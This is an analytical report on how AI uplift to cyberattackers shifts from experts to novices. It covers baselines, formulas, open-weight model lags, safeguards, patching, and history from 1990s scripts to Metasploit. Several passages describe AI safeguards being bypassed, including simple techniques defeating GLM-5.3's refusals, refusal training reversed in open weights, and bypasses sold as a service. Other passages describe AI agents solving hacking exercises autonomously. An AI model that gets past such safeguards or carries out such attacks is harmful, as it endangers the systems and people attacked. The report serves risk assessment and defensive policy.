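# When AI Help for Cyberattackers Shifts from Experts to Novices, and How to Detect It

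## What it means for uplift to shift from experts to novices

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computer systems, disrupt them or steal from them. Carrying one out has usually taken skill, or a tool that a skilled person built. Artificial intelligence (AI) can supply some of that skill. Researchers use the word *uplift* for how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available means, such as web search. An *expert* is someone who could carry out the attack without AI, though perhaps more slowly or on fewer targets. A *novice* lacks the training to carry it out unaided. Both can gain from the same AI model, though not necessarily at the same time. The *lag* is the time between when experts first use a capability effectively and when novices do. The *shift* is the point after which novices carry out most of the additional successful attacks that AI makes possible.

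### Attacks, attackers and baselines

Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks* lists four stages in most attacks: survey, delivery, breach and affect. The attacker looks for weaknesses in a target, gets into a position to use one (often through a deceptive email), gains access, and then does the damage, for instance by stealing data or encrypting it for ransom. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, divides the work more finely, into 14 objectives running from reconnaissance to impact. An attack fails if the attacker cannot complete every necessary stage.

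Attackers range from hobbyists to state agencies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, places them on a five-level scale of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale.

| Level | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
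| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people ahead of the public state of the art, years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

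The scale ranks operations, not people. Even an experienced hacker is running an OC1 operation when launching untargeted attacks on every system in reach. The benchmark for OC1 is a person who already has some professional expertise, so a true novice belongs at the bottom of the table or just below it.

Other sources draw the line between novices and experts differently. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), put hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists in a tier with "novice cyber skills". One AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its cyber threshold at a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. That person would count as an expert for easy attacks and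 a novice for hard ones. A finding about "novices" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whom the researchers counted as novices.

Measured uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the person being helped. The same developer's framework counts only uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats, reproduced in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest task in its benchmarks.

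These choices can give the same model very different scores. If evaluators compare every new model with last year's free one, each increase in uplift may look small while the total keeps growing. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) called this a "boiling frog" problem. To tell when uplift shifted from experts to novices, evaluators have to use the same baseline for both groups and keep it fixed over time.

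### Learning, assistance and replacement

People use "novice uplift" for three quite different things.

The first is learning, where a novice studies with a chatbot and gains a skill they can then use without it. Every new person has to spend time learning the skill again.

With assistance, the novice stays in charge of the task while the model explains, drafts and corrects. The novice's own limits still matter, because they have to ask useful questions and notice wrong answers. Skill with AI matters too. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete newcomer to generative AI to show little uplift at first, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Learning and assistance can also overlap. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised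 trial at RAND, distinguishes "onboarding" uplift, which gets a novice started, from "execution" uplift across the whole task.

With replacement, an AI agent (a language model that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal by itself) does the work, and the person supplies little more than the goal. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code a set of hacking exercises that people had attempted with 2025 chatbots. Those people had eight hours, and almost none finished the harder exercises. In April 2026 the agent solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The human operator mostly dealt with processes that hung.

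That is strong evidence about the agent but somewhat weaker evidence about novices, because the researchers ran the agent themselves and the exercises had no defender who could notice an intruder and respond. Even so, the user's lack of knowledge did not affect the outcome, which is what separates replacement from assistance. Free attack frameworks such as ARTEX, which connect agents to hacking tools, now offer the same division of labour outside the laboratory. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that attackers are using tools of this kind to breach corporate networks within hours.

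The distinction bears directly on the lag. Learning spreads at the speed of people, whereas a product that replaces skill reaches every user on the day of its release. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) makes a similar point about small criminals. Most will not become advanced hackers, but many may use services in which somebody else has packaged the capability. (*Packaging* means turning a technique that needs skill into a product that works without it.)

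Replacement also makes attackers harder to classify. Investigators have long inferred an attacker's skill from the quality of the attack, but a polished intrusion may now be the work of a novice using AI. After analysing 832 cases of malicious use of its models, Anthropic concluded in 2026 that the old ways of telling high-risk from low-risk actors work less well now that AI can chain many parts of an attack together. Researchers counting novices therefore have to classify people by what they could do without AI. Otherwise, the people AI helps would no longer count as novices, and the count would miss their progress.

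### A formula for the shift

For each group, the number of attacks that AI adds is:

added successful attacks = number of people × attempts per person × rise in success rate

The novice share is the uplift to novices divided by the total uplift to novices and experts. The shift happens when that share rises above 50% and stays there.

Take an invented example, with one attempt per person:

| | Experts | Novices, small gain | Novices, larger gain |
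|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Success rate without AI | 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Success rate with AI | 45% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Added successful attacks | 150 | 100 | 900 |
| Novice share of added attacks | – | 40% | 86% |

In the last column, novices make up most of the count, even though 99% of them still fail. Because there are a hundred novices for every expert, novices need only a hundredth of the experts' gain in success rate to add as many successes. The experts gained 15 percentage points, so the novices match them with a rise of 0.15 points, from 0.1% to 0.25%. A trial with 50 novices in each arm would have almost no chance of detecting a change that small.

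In the middle column, the novices' success rate doubles while the experts' rises by half, so the novices gain more by the usual ratio, yet most of the added attacks come from experts. The NCSC's 2024 forecast that the least skilled would get "significant uplift (from low base)" in phishing and similar deception needs the qualifier in brackets, because a large relative gain from a low base can still add few attacks.

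Moderate help at every step of an attack can raise a novice's chance of success tenfold, because the gains multiply. Murray and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each necessary step, given success at the step before. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 25% chance at each. The overall chance is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1%. If help raises the chance at each step to 40%, the overall chance rises to about 1%. Experts who go from 30% to 45% overall need only improve from about 79% to 85% per step.

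By the same arithmetic, help with four of the five steps adds nothing for novices who cannot do the fifth at all. In its 2024 table, the NCSC expected less-skilled attackers to gain in every stage listed except lateral movement, which means spreading from the first compromised machine to others on the network. An agent that handles the whole sequence would remove this gap.

The formula counts only the attacks that AI adds, but an observer sees the total. In the example, novices carry out 100 of 400 successful attacks before AI and 1,000 of 1,450, or 69%, after the larger gain. Their share of the added attacks is 86%. In practice, even the total is uncertain. AI's effect on the frequency of attacks remains unknown, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a recorded increase could come from better detection.

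A fair objection to multiplying these factors is that they affect one another. A commenter named Fabien raised it in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post that sets out the method behind the models of Murray and colleagues. Attempts may soar once an attack proves profitable, and defenders who lose enough money will improve their defences. The post's writers agreed that treating the factors as independent is a limitation. The formula still works for counting successful attacks, because people times average attempts times average success gives the total whatever drives each factor. But it is unreliable for forecasting, because raising the novices' success rate to 1% may also change the other factors.

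Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level or high-level attackers more. Amateur phishing showed the largest gain from the AI of October 2025. But each scenario pairs one level of attacker with a different kind of attack, so differences between levels could reflect the type of attack rather than the attacker's skill. For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came from language models playing the part of experts. The result is therefore weak evidence about which group AI helps more, particularly as it predates the agents of 2026.

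### New attackers and better attackers

The simple formula assumes that the number of people and the number of attempts they make stay constant. AI can change both, so a group's total uplift is the number of successful attacks it would carry out with AI minus the number it would carry out without it.

Suppose the 1,000 experts also use AI to make two attempts each instead of one. Their successful attacks rise from 300 to 900, an increase of 600, and the novice share in the last column falls from 86% to 60%. Automation that speeds up experts can therefore delay the shift even while novices improve.

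Recruiting new attackers has the opposite effect. If 50,000 people who would never have tried an attack now make one attempt each, with a 1% success rate, all 500 successes are new, because these people, unlike existing attackers, have no past successes to subtract. Studies that express uplift as a ratio have trouble accounting for this. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking uranium-processing equipment, where the baseline has no attackers and no attempts, so there is nothing to multiply.

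Whether novices increase the number of attacks also depends on whether existing attackers leave easy targets untouched. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that they leave plenty, citing the 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber. Two criminals paid a programmer for a script that found more than 100,000 working credentials. Before their arrest, they used only Uber's credentials and one other set, leaving over 99.99% unused. One case from 2016 is not conclusive, but it suggests that a shortage of attackers, rather than of easy targets, was limiting the number of attacks.

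Lack of ability is only one of the things that keep people from attempting cyberattacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI lowers the knowledge barrier for attacks by smaller groups, but that motivation and organisation still limit who attempts them. A trial that gives volunteers a task and pays them to try it can show how much better AI makes them at attacking, but it provides very little evidence of how many people would attempt an attack without being asked or paid.

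The two routes affect defenders differently, because better attackers succeed in a larger share of their attempts, while newcomers add to the number of attempts. An organisation that faces 100 independent attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has roughly a 10% chance of at least one breach. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, that rises to 63%.

### Count and severity

Even when most of the added attacks come from novices, most of the added harm may still come from experts. In the earlier example, novices added 900 attacks and experts added 150. If a novice's attack costs its victim $10,000 and an expert's costs $1 million (also invented figures), novices account for 86% of the added attacks but about 6% of the added damage.

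Novices can be expected to reach mostly badly defended victims. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists which methods of stealing an AI company's research secrets were feasible at each level of the OC scale. Even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, methods that succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. RAND's earlier study of AI model theft identified eight methods that were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for states. In the ransomware scenarios of Murray and colleagues, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but hardly changed the number targeting large ones.

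Small gains for expert attackers can also matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that in biological threats, states may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but a modest improvement can count for more when combined with specialist staff and advanced infrastructure. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

Averages also obscure rare catastrophes. Murray and colleagues warn that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which a few extreme events make up much of the expected loss. A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, is an obvious candidate for such an event. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed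 that the AI capability under study was widely available. The sample was small and the uncertainty high. But one such worm would do over a thousand times the damage of all 900 novice attacks in the example, while barely changing the share of attacks by novices.

Low-skilled attackers have tended to carry out less severe attacks because severe ones required skill. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC still expected that advanced attacks would need skilled people in the loop until 2027, while novices gained mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption. This pattern holds reasonably well when AI assists attackers, but less well when an agent replaces their skill, because the severity of an attack then depends on what the agent can do and what its user wants.

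## What sets the length of the lag

If an agent can do the work, a novice should catch up with experts as soon as both have access to it. Several factors could delay this: access to a capable model, the safeguards on it, the skill to direct it, unwritten practical knowledge, the wait for a ready-made product, motive and fear of arrest, and how quickly defenders patch. Some of these hold back all attackers equally, and only those that hold back novices more than experts lengthen the lag.

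### Access to a capable model

The strongest AI models usually run only on their developers' servers, where the developers can monitor customers and turn them away. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it outside its developer's supervision. Researchers therefore track how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

In October 2026, the leading open-weight model in cyber capability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 scored the same as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

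Britain's AI Security Institute had found a slightly smaller gap in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and several long exercises on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier, but on the network exercises it only matched a model almost seven months older. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed the frontier by six to ten months.

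*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also puts GLM-5.2 level with a model from four months earlier. Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the hacking tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, had doubled in length every 5.7 months since 2024. The two figures imply that the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

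The gap in general ability tends to be smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for early 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates 93 days for the leading open model in December.

| Source | Published | Ability | Open-weight gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
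| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The tests differ, so a difference of a month or two between rows means little. In particular, Barry's figure is not good evidence that the gap widened after July.

Price matters too, though less than it did. One of AISI's exercises is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Almost anyone can afford $1.19, but DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Bigger budgets still buy better results, so a well-funded gang can get more out of the same model than a teenager can. In the Lyptus study,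 one OpenAI model went from handling three-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks when the researchers let it process five times as much text.

Developers can also restrict who gets a model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. (An *exploit* is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a flaw in software.) Selected defenders got access through Project Glasswing and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards pass some requests to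 a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

Z.ai also staged its release, but more briefly, delaying GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August and giving selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had less than five months before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

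The degree of similarity is debatable. Fasano and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as what Anthropic had been expecting, but a lag of six to seven months would match it to models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both descriptions could be right, because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and a model can have one dangerous ability while scoring lower on an index that combines many tests.

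Restricting a model's release is still worthwhile if defenders use the few months it gives them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already made restricted release pointless, but this was premature, given the gap that AISI measured weeks later.

Whether restricted release lengthens the lag is less clear. Withholding a model keeps it from experts as well as novices, and both could download GLM-5.3's weights on the day Z.ai published them. Restriction mainly delays when either group can start. Experts gain a lead from access only where they get it earlier or get more of it, for instance through larger budgets or contacts. In a warning covered by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC noted that attackers also buy access from illegal resellers. Experienced criminals presumably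 find these sellers sooner.

### Falling costs and the adaptation buffer

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why any given capability spreads in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of training a model to a fixed standard keeps falling. More organisations can then afford to reach that standard, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The richest developers use the same savings to build better models, which they call the performance effect. If the cost fell by two thirds each year, a $100 million model would cost about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four, but a company still spending $100 million would by then be far ahead.

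However, novice attackers don't need to train a model themselves. Once one organisation trains a model and publishes the weights, anyone can download it. So even if training costs fall gradually, the capability can reach the public in a day.

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments may be able to keep track of the most advanced models, because few organisations can afford to build them. But the same trend makes it harder every year to keep a fixed capability scarce, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

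Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widespread. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and evaluators can do so by spotting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner's suggestions for using it include training critical infrastructure operators, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning how to recover from a major attack.

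The buffer may be shorter than such projects need. Toner wrote that something that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year. Toner also worries that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would leave almost no buffer, because the models would already be widely available. Attack frameworks are a plausible example of such a technique, since they let people do more with models they already have.

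The adaptation buffer starts when a capability first appears, perhaps in a laboratory where no attacker can use it, while the lag between experts and novices starts only when skilled attackers first use it effectively. A long buffer could therefore come before a very short lag, if the first public version of the capability is as easy for novices to use as for experts.

### Safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they also filter conversations and ban abusive customers. These measures should hold back novices more than experts, because a skilled attacker can do a refused step by hand and a novice can't. Of all the proposed causes, working safeguards are perhaps the most likely to lengthen the lag itself.

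Safeguards lengthen the lag only while every sufficiently capable model has them. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic designed the tests and competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so the comparison deserves some caution. However, AISI, which sells no models, also reported that safeguards on earlier open-weight models barely impeded its testing. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can often reverse its training to refuse.

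Novices can also rely on experts to get around safeguards. In its 2025 forecast, the NCSC expected skilled criminals to focus on this and then sell the results as a service. If they succeed, their customers will need no skill of their own to do the same.

### Does AI level skill or amplify it?

Someone still has to tell a model what to do and notice when it goes wrong. The lag should be short if AI mostly helps weaker performers, but novices could fall further behind if it mostly helps people who already know what they are doing. Economists have found both patterns in ordinary work.

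*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant to suggest replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past conversations, and the researchers think it passed the best agents' habits on to the rest.

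Otis, Clarke and colleagues found the opposite in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half got an AI business adviser and half got a written guide. The adviser made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by 15% or more, but those who had been struggling did nearly 10% worse than similar owners without it. Both kinds of owner had the same adviser, so the difference lay in what they asked it and what they did with the answers.

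Writing a convincing phishing email is a bit like answering a customer, because the task is short and familiar and a good suggestion can be used unchanged. Breaking into an unfamiliar network is more like running a business, because the attacker has to choose among many possible actions and may not find out for some time that one was a mistake. This evidence suggests that AI would narrow the gap between novices and experts sooner in phishing than in intrusion.

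The support-centre result may not apply to novice attackers, though, because even the newest agents had been hired to do the job and could do it without AI. By the definition used for attackers, they were slow experts rather than novices. Intrusions are also all or nothing, so while a 30% improvement lets a support agent resolve more problems, someone who gets 30% further through an intrusion may still fail.

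In both studies, AI assisted people rather than replacing them. When an agent does the work, as in the RAND retest, there is much less human skill left to level or amplify. The amplifying effect could therefore be real but last only until agents can direct and check their own work.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Experienced intruders know things that are hard to find in any manual, such as which activity will alarm a particular company's security team. A model that learns mainly from text might lack this knowledge. Experts using the model could fill in the gaps themselves, but a novice relying on it would have the same gaps as the model.

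This barrier is probably lower in hacking than in laboratory biology, where trials with novices test it more directly. An agent attacking a computer can try something, read the response and try again, which is also how people pick up much of their tacit knowledge. Progress on AISI's simulated networks fits this view. In July, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model for 11 of the 32 steps in the company-network exercise and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking ability or could not keep a long plan going. By 1 December, two AI models had solved AISI's hardest network, whose builders had planted no flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

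However, the networks that AISI described in July had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they left out much of what an intruder learns from experience. They also left out the business side of crime, such as judging what a victim will pay or turning a ransom into spendable money. A novice with an excellent agent might break in and still fail to profit.

### Packaging

An expert may need months to turn a technique into a tool, but other users then need only to run it. The NCSC judged in 2024 that capable groups would almost certainly sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. If so, the lag depends less on how fast novices learn than on how soon an expert decides to build a product.

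Experts have reason to delay sharing an attack method, because it loses value as more people use it and defenders learn to recognise it and fix the weakness behind it. A criminal might keep the best methods private and sell the old ones, but that only works if nobody else publishes an equivalent. According to Martin, the frameworks that attackers adopted in autumn 2026 were meant for red teams, the people whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. The people who built those frameworks therefore did not need a criminal motive to share them.

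### Motive and fear of arrest

Most criminals are after money, and many will stick with an old method that still pays. Researchers have formalised this idea as the "work-averse attacker", and *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) applies it to AI. In September, Sanabria had seen little evidence that attackers were routinely using AI to create zero-days, meaning exploits for flaws that have no fix yet. Sanabria thought this was probably because opportunistic attackers still had plenty of flaws to exploit that had been public for years.

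The same reluctance could shorten the lag later. As long as AI takes effort to use, people who dislike effort will leave it to enthusiasts. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt it quickly once it can do the entire job. They would then prefer the tools that take the least effort, which are the ones novices can use.

The effect of fear of arrest is harder to judge. A developer that hosts a model can watch for abuse and ban accounts, and its records might help investigators. An open-weight model run on a private computer gives the developer no such records. That should reassure a nervous beginner, but the attack still leaves traces on the victim's systems, and collecting the money is still risky. Experts are better at avoiding detection, so fear of arrest ought to deter novices more, but novices may not know how easily investigators could find them.

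In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. That judgement covers people who are already hostile and leaves open how many others would try an attack if it became almost effortless.

### Defenders' patching

When a capability reaches novices late, fewer targets may be left. If experts exploit a flaw in January and novices get a tool for it in July, defenders have had six months to install the fix. Fast patching can therefore lengthen the lag, in some cases indefinitely. This is the main hope behind giving defenders early access to models such as Mythos Preview.

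After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and then every affected organisation has to install it. The NCSC warned in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. It also forecast a divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. Novices can succeed against those neglected systems even if they attack late.

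Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish some fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Users could not have protected themselves by patching quickly, because the update had not reached them yet. A capable agent in novices' hands would therefore give attackers the advantage, since defenders would have to finish distributing a fix before attackers could exploit it.

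### From benchmark scores to numbers of attacks

None of these arguments shows how many attacks a more capable AI model would add. Murray and colleagues try to estimate this with nine risk models, using scores on two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench tests AI models on flaws in real software.

For each scenario, the researchers first use threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk without useful AI. This requires estimating the number of attackers, their yearly attempts, their chance of success and the damage per success. Experts then estimate what each value would be if AI could perform benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A simulation draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of yearly damage.

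As an invented example, suppose that without AI, 200 attackers each make five attempts a year and 2% of attempts succeed, which gives 20 successful attacks a year. Suppose also that experts think AI at a certain benchmark score would mean 300 attackers, eight attempts each and a 3% success rate, which gives 72 successful attacks a year. The total is 3.6 times as high, although none of the three estimates doubled.

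The link between benchmark and attack is thus a matter of judgement. In a Delphi study, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the values for one scenario, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and then estimated again. Language models estimated the values for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked these estimates for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the models' probabilities were close to the specialists', but the models often predicted much less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers.

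The humans also disagreed most about those quantities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This makes the shift to novices more difficult to predict, because it depends heavily on how many people AI brings in. If the number of attackers in the example could be anywhere from 250 to 2,000, the number of successes could be anywhere from 60 to 480.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated that the AI of 2025 already increased risk. No single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The method also can't measure further improvement once AI can do every task in a benchmark. The models estimate what would happen at a given level of capability, but not when each group would get that capability, so a forecast of the lag would need separate estimates of those dates.

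### The NCSC's forecasts and what happened

The NCSC did attach dates. Its two forecasts divide attackers into roughly the same three groups.

| Attackers | NCSC in January 2024, for the next two years | NCSC in May 2025, to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Best placed to use AI in advanced operations | In the near term, the only group able to use AI's full potential |
| Less capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Gains mainly in reconnaissance, deception and data theft; will pass tools on to novices | Will adapt commercial and open models; skilled criminals will sell AI tools as a service |
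| Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Easier access to victims' devices and accounts | Gains from a low base in opportunistic information gathering and disruption |

The 2024 forecast predicted that AI would narrow the gap, in relative terms, between novices and more skilled attackers. It predicted at least as much uplift for novices as for the middle group at all but one stage of an attack. For advanced operations, it predicted that the gap would widen, because success would depend on expertise and good training data, and states with large private collections of malware would have an advantage.

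The forecast that AI tools would spread has held up well. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin. It attributed the rise largely to attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or resold access. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, as predicted in both forecasts, but a rise in attacks doesn't show how many of the attackers were novices. The tools also spread somewhat differently than predicted. The NCSC had emphasised criminals selling services, but much of the packaged tooling turned out to be free.

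The NCSC's expectation that advanced uses would stay with states has proved less accurate. Commercial developers built general-purpose models that could produce complex exploits, and within months Z.ai had put one, GLM-5.3, online for anyone to download. An attacker with $1,000 and this model doesn't need a government's malware collection. The NCSC had also said in 2024 that there was a realistic possibility that expertise and data would matter less as better models spread. States may still be far ahead in practice, but they rarely publish their operations, so outsiders can't easily check.

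The 2025 forecast also judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. On the British government's probability scale, "unlikely" means roughly a 25% to 35% chance. The prediction may still prove correct, since models solving a test network is different from criminals automating an advanced attack on a defended company. But the NCSC no longer treats the prospect as distant. It responded to AISI's result on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, and its newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends its projections to 2028.

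## Metasploit and exploit kits

Hackers packaged their skills for other people long before AI agents existed. Metasploit, a free collection of exploits for security testers, appeared in 2003. By 2006 criminals also had exploit kits, software that infects the computers of people who visit a website. Both let people run attacks they could not have written themselves, so their histories offer a rough test of how much packaging shortens the lag.

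### Scripts in the 1990s

The earliest evidence predates both Metasploit and exploit kits. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) used incident reports to the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for computer security problems, to trace break-ins through flaws in three pieces of internet software between 1996 and 1999. The paper notes when somebody disclosed each flaw and when somebody first "scripted" it, meaning they wrote a program or instructions that people with little or no skill could use.

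| Flaw | Disclosed | First known script | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf, a web directory program | February 1996 | June 1996 | 4 months |
| IMAP mail server, first flaw | March 1997 | May 1997 | 2 months |
| IMAP mail server, second flaw | July 1998 | July 1998 | 6 days |
| BIND, which looks up internet addresses | April 1998 | About June 1998 | Almost 2 months |

Very few phf break-ins came before the script. The number rose sharply in August 1996, two months after the script and six months after disclosure, and break-ins continued until November 1998. The IMAP flaws followed a similar curve. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automating an attack, rather than just disclosing the flaw, set off widespread intrusions. In every case a fix had been available for at least a month before the victims reported break-ins, so the later attackers were exploiting machines whose owners had not installed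 it.

The phf case also provides evidence of the attackers' skill. The flaw was easy to exploit with or without a script, and it gave an intruder almost complete control of the server. The published script only downloaded the password file, and most reported intrusions went no further. Arbaugh and colleagues took this as a sign that "script kiddies", inexperienced intruders who depend on other people's tools, were running the script without understanding it. Later studies rarely have such evidence because they only count attacks.

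Arbaugh and colleagues studied only four flaws, chosen from the software with the most reported incidents, and victims reported only some of their break-ins. Part of the later surge may also have been a delayed effect of disclosure, since a script can't appear until somebody knows about the flaw. Still, the timing fits the idea that most attackers were waiting for a tool.

### Metasploit

The American security researcher HD Moore founded the Metasploit Project in the summer of 2003 as a public resource for exploit research, as Koziol (2013) recounts in *HD Moore on Security*. At the time, professional testers kept private collections of exploits. In TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, Moore recalls that this code was buggy, hard to maintain and often needed major changes for each job. Metasploit was meant to replace these collections with a single tool that had a consistent interface.

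Metasploit separates the exploit, which gets into a system, from the payload, the code that runs afterward. Rich (2013), in *Shattered Windows*, explains that users could quickly combine the two instead of coding an attack by hand. Once one skilled person had gotten an exploit working, everybody could use it. Users still had to find a vulnerable target and know what to do once inside.

The project grew from one developer into a small team and then a large community before the security company Rapid7 bought it. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) dates the purchase to 2008, though most accounts put it in 2009. Rapid7 sold a commercial version and kept the original free. Rapid7 (2012) announced in December that Metasploit contained 1,000 exploits and had been gaining about four a week since version 4.0. Outsiders had written more than half of them.

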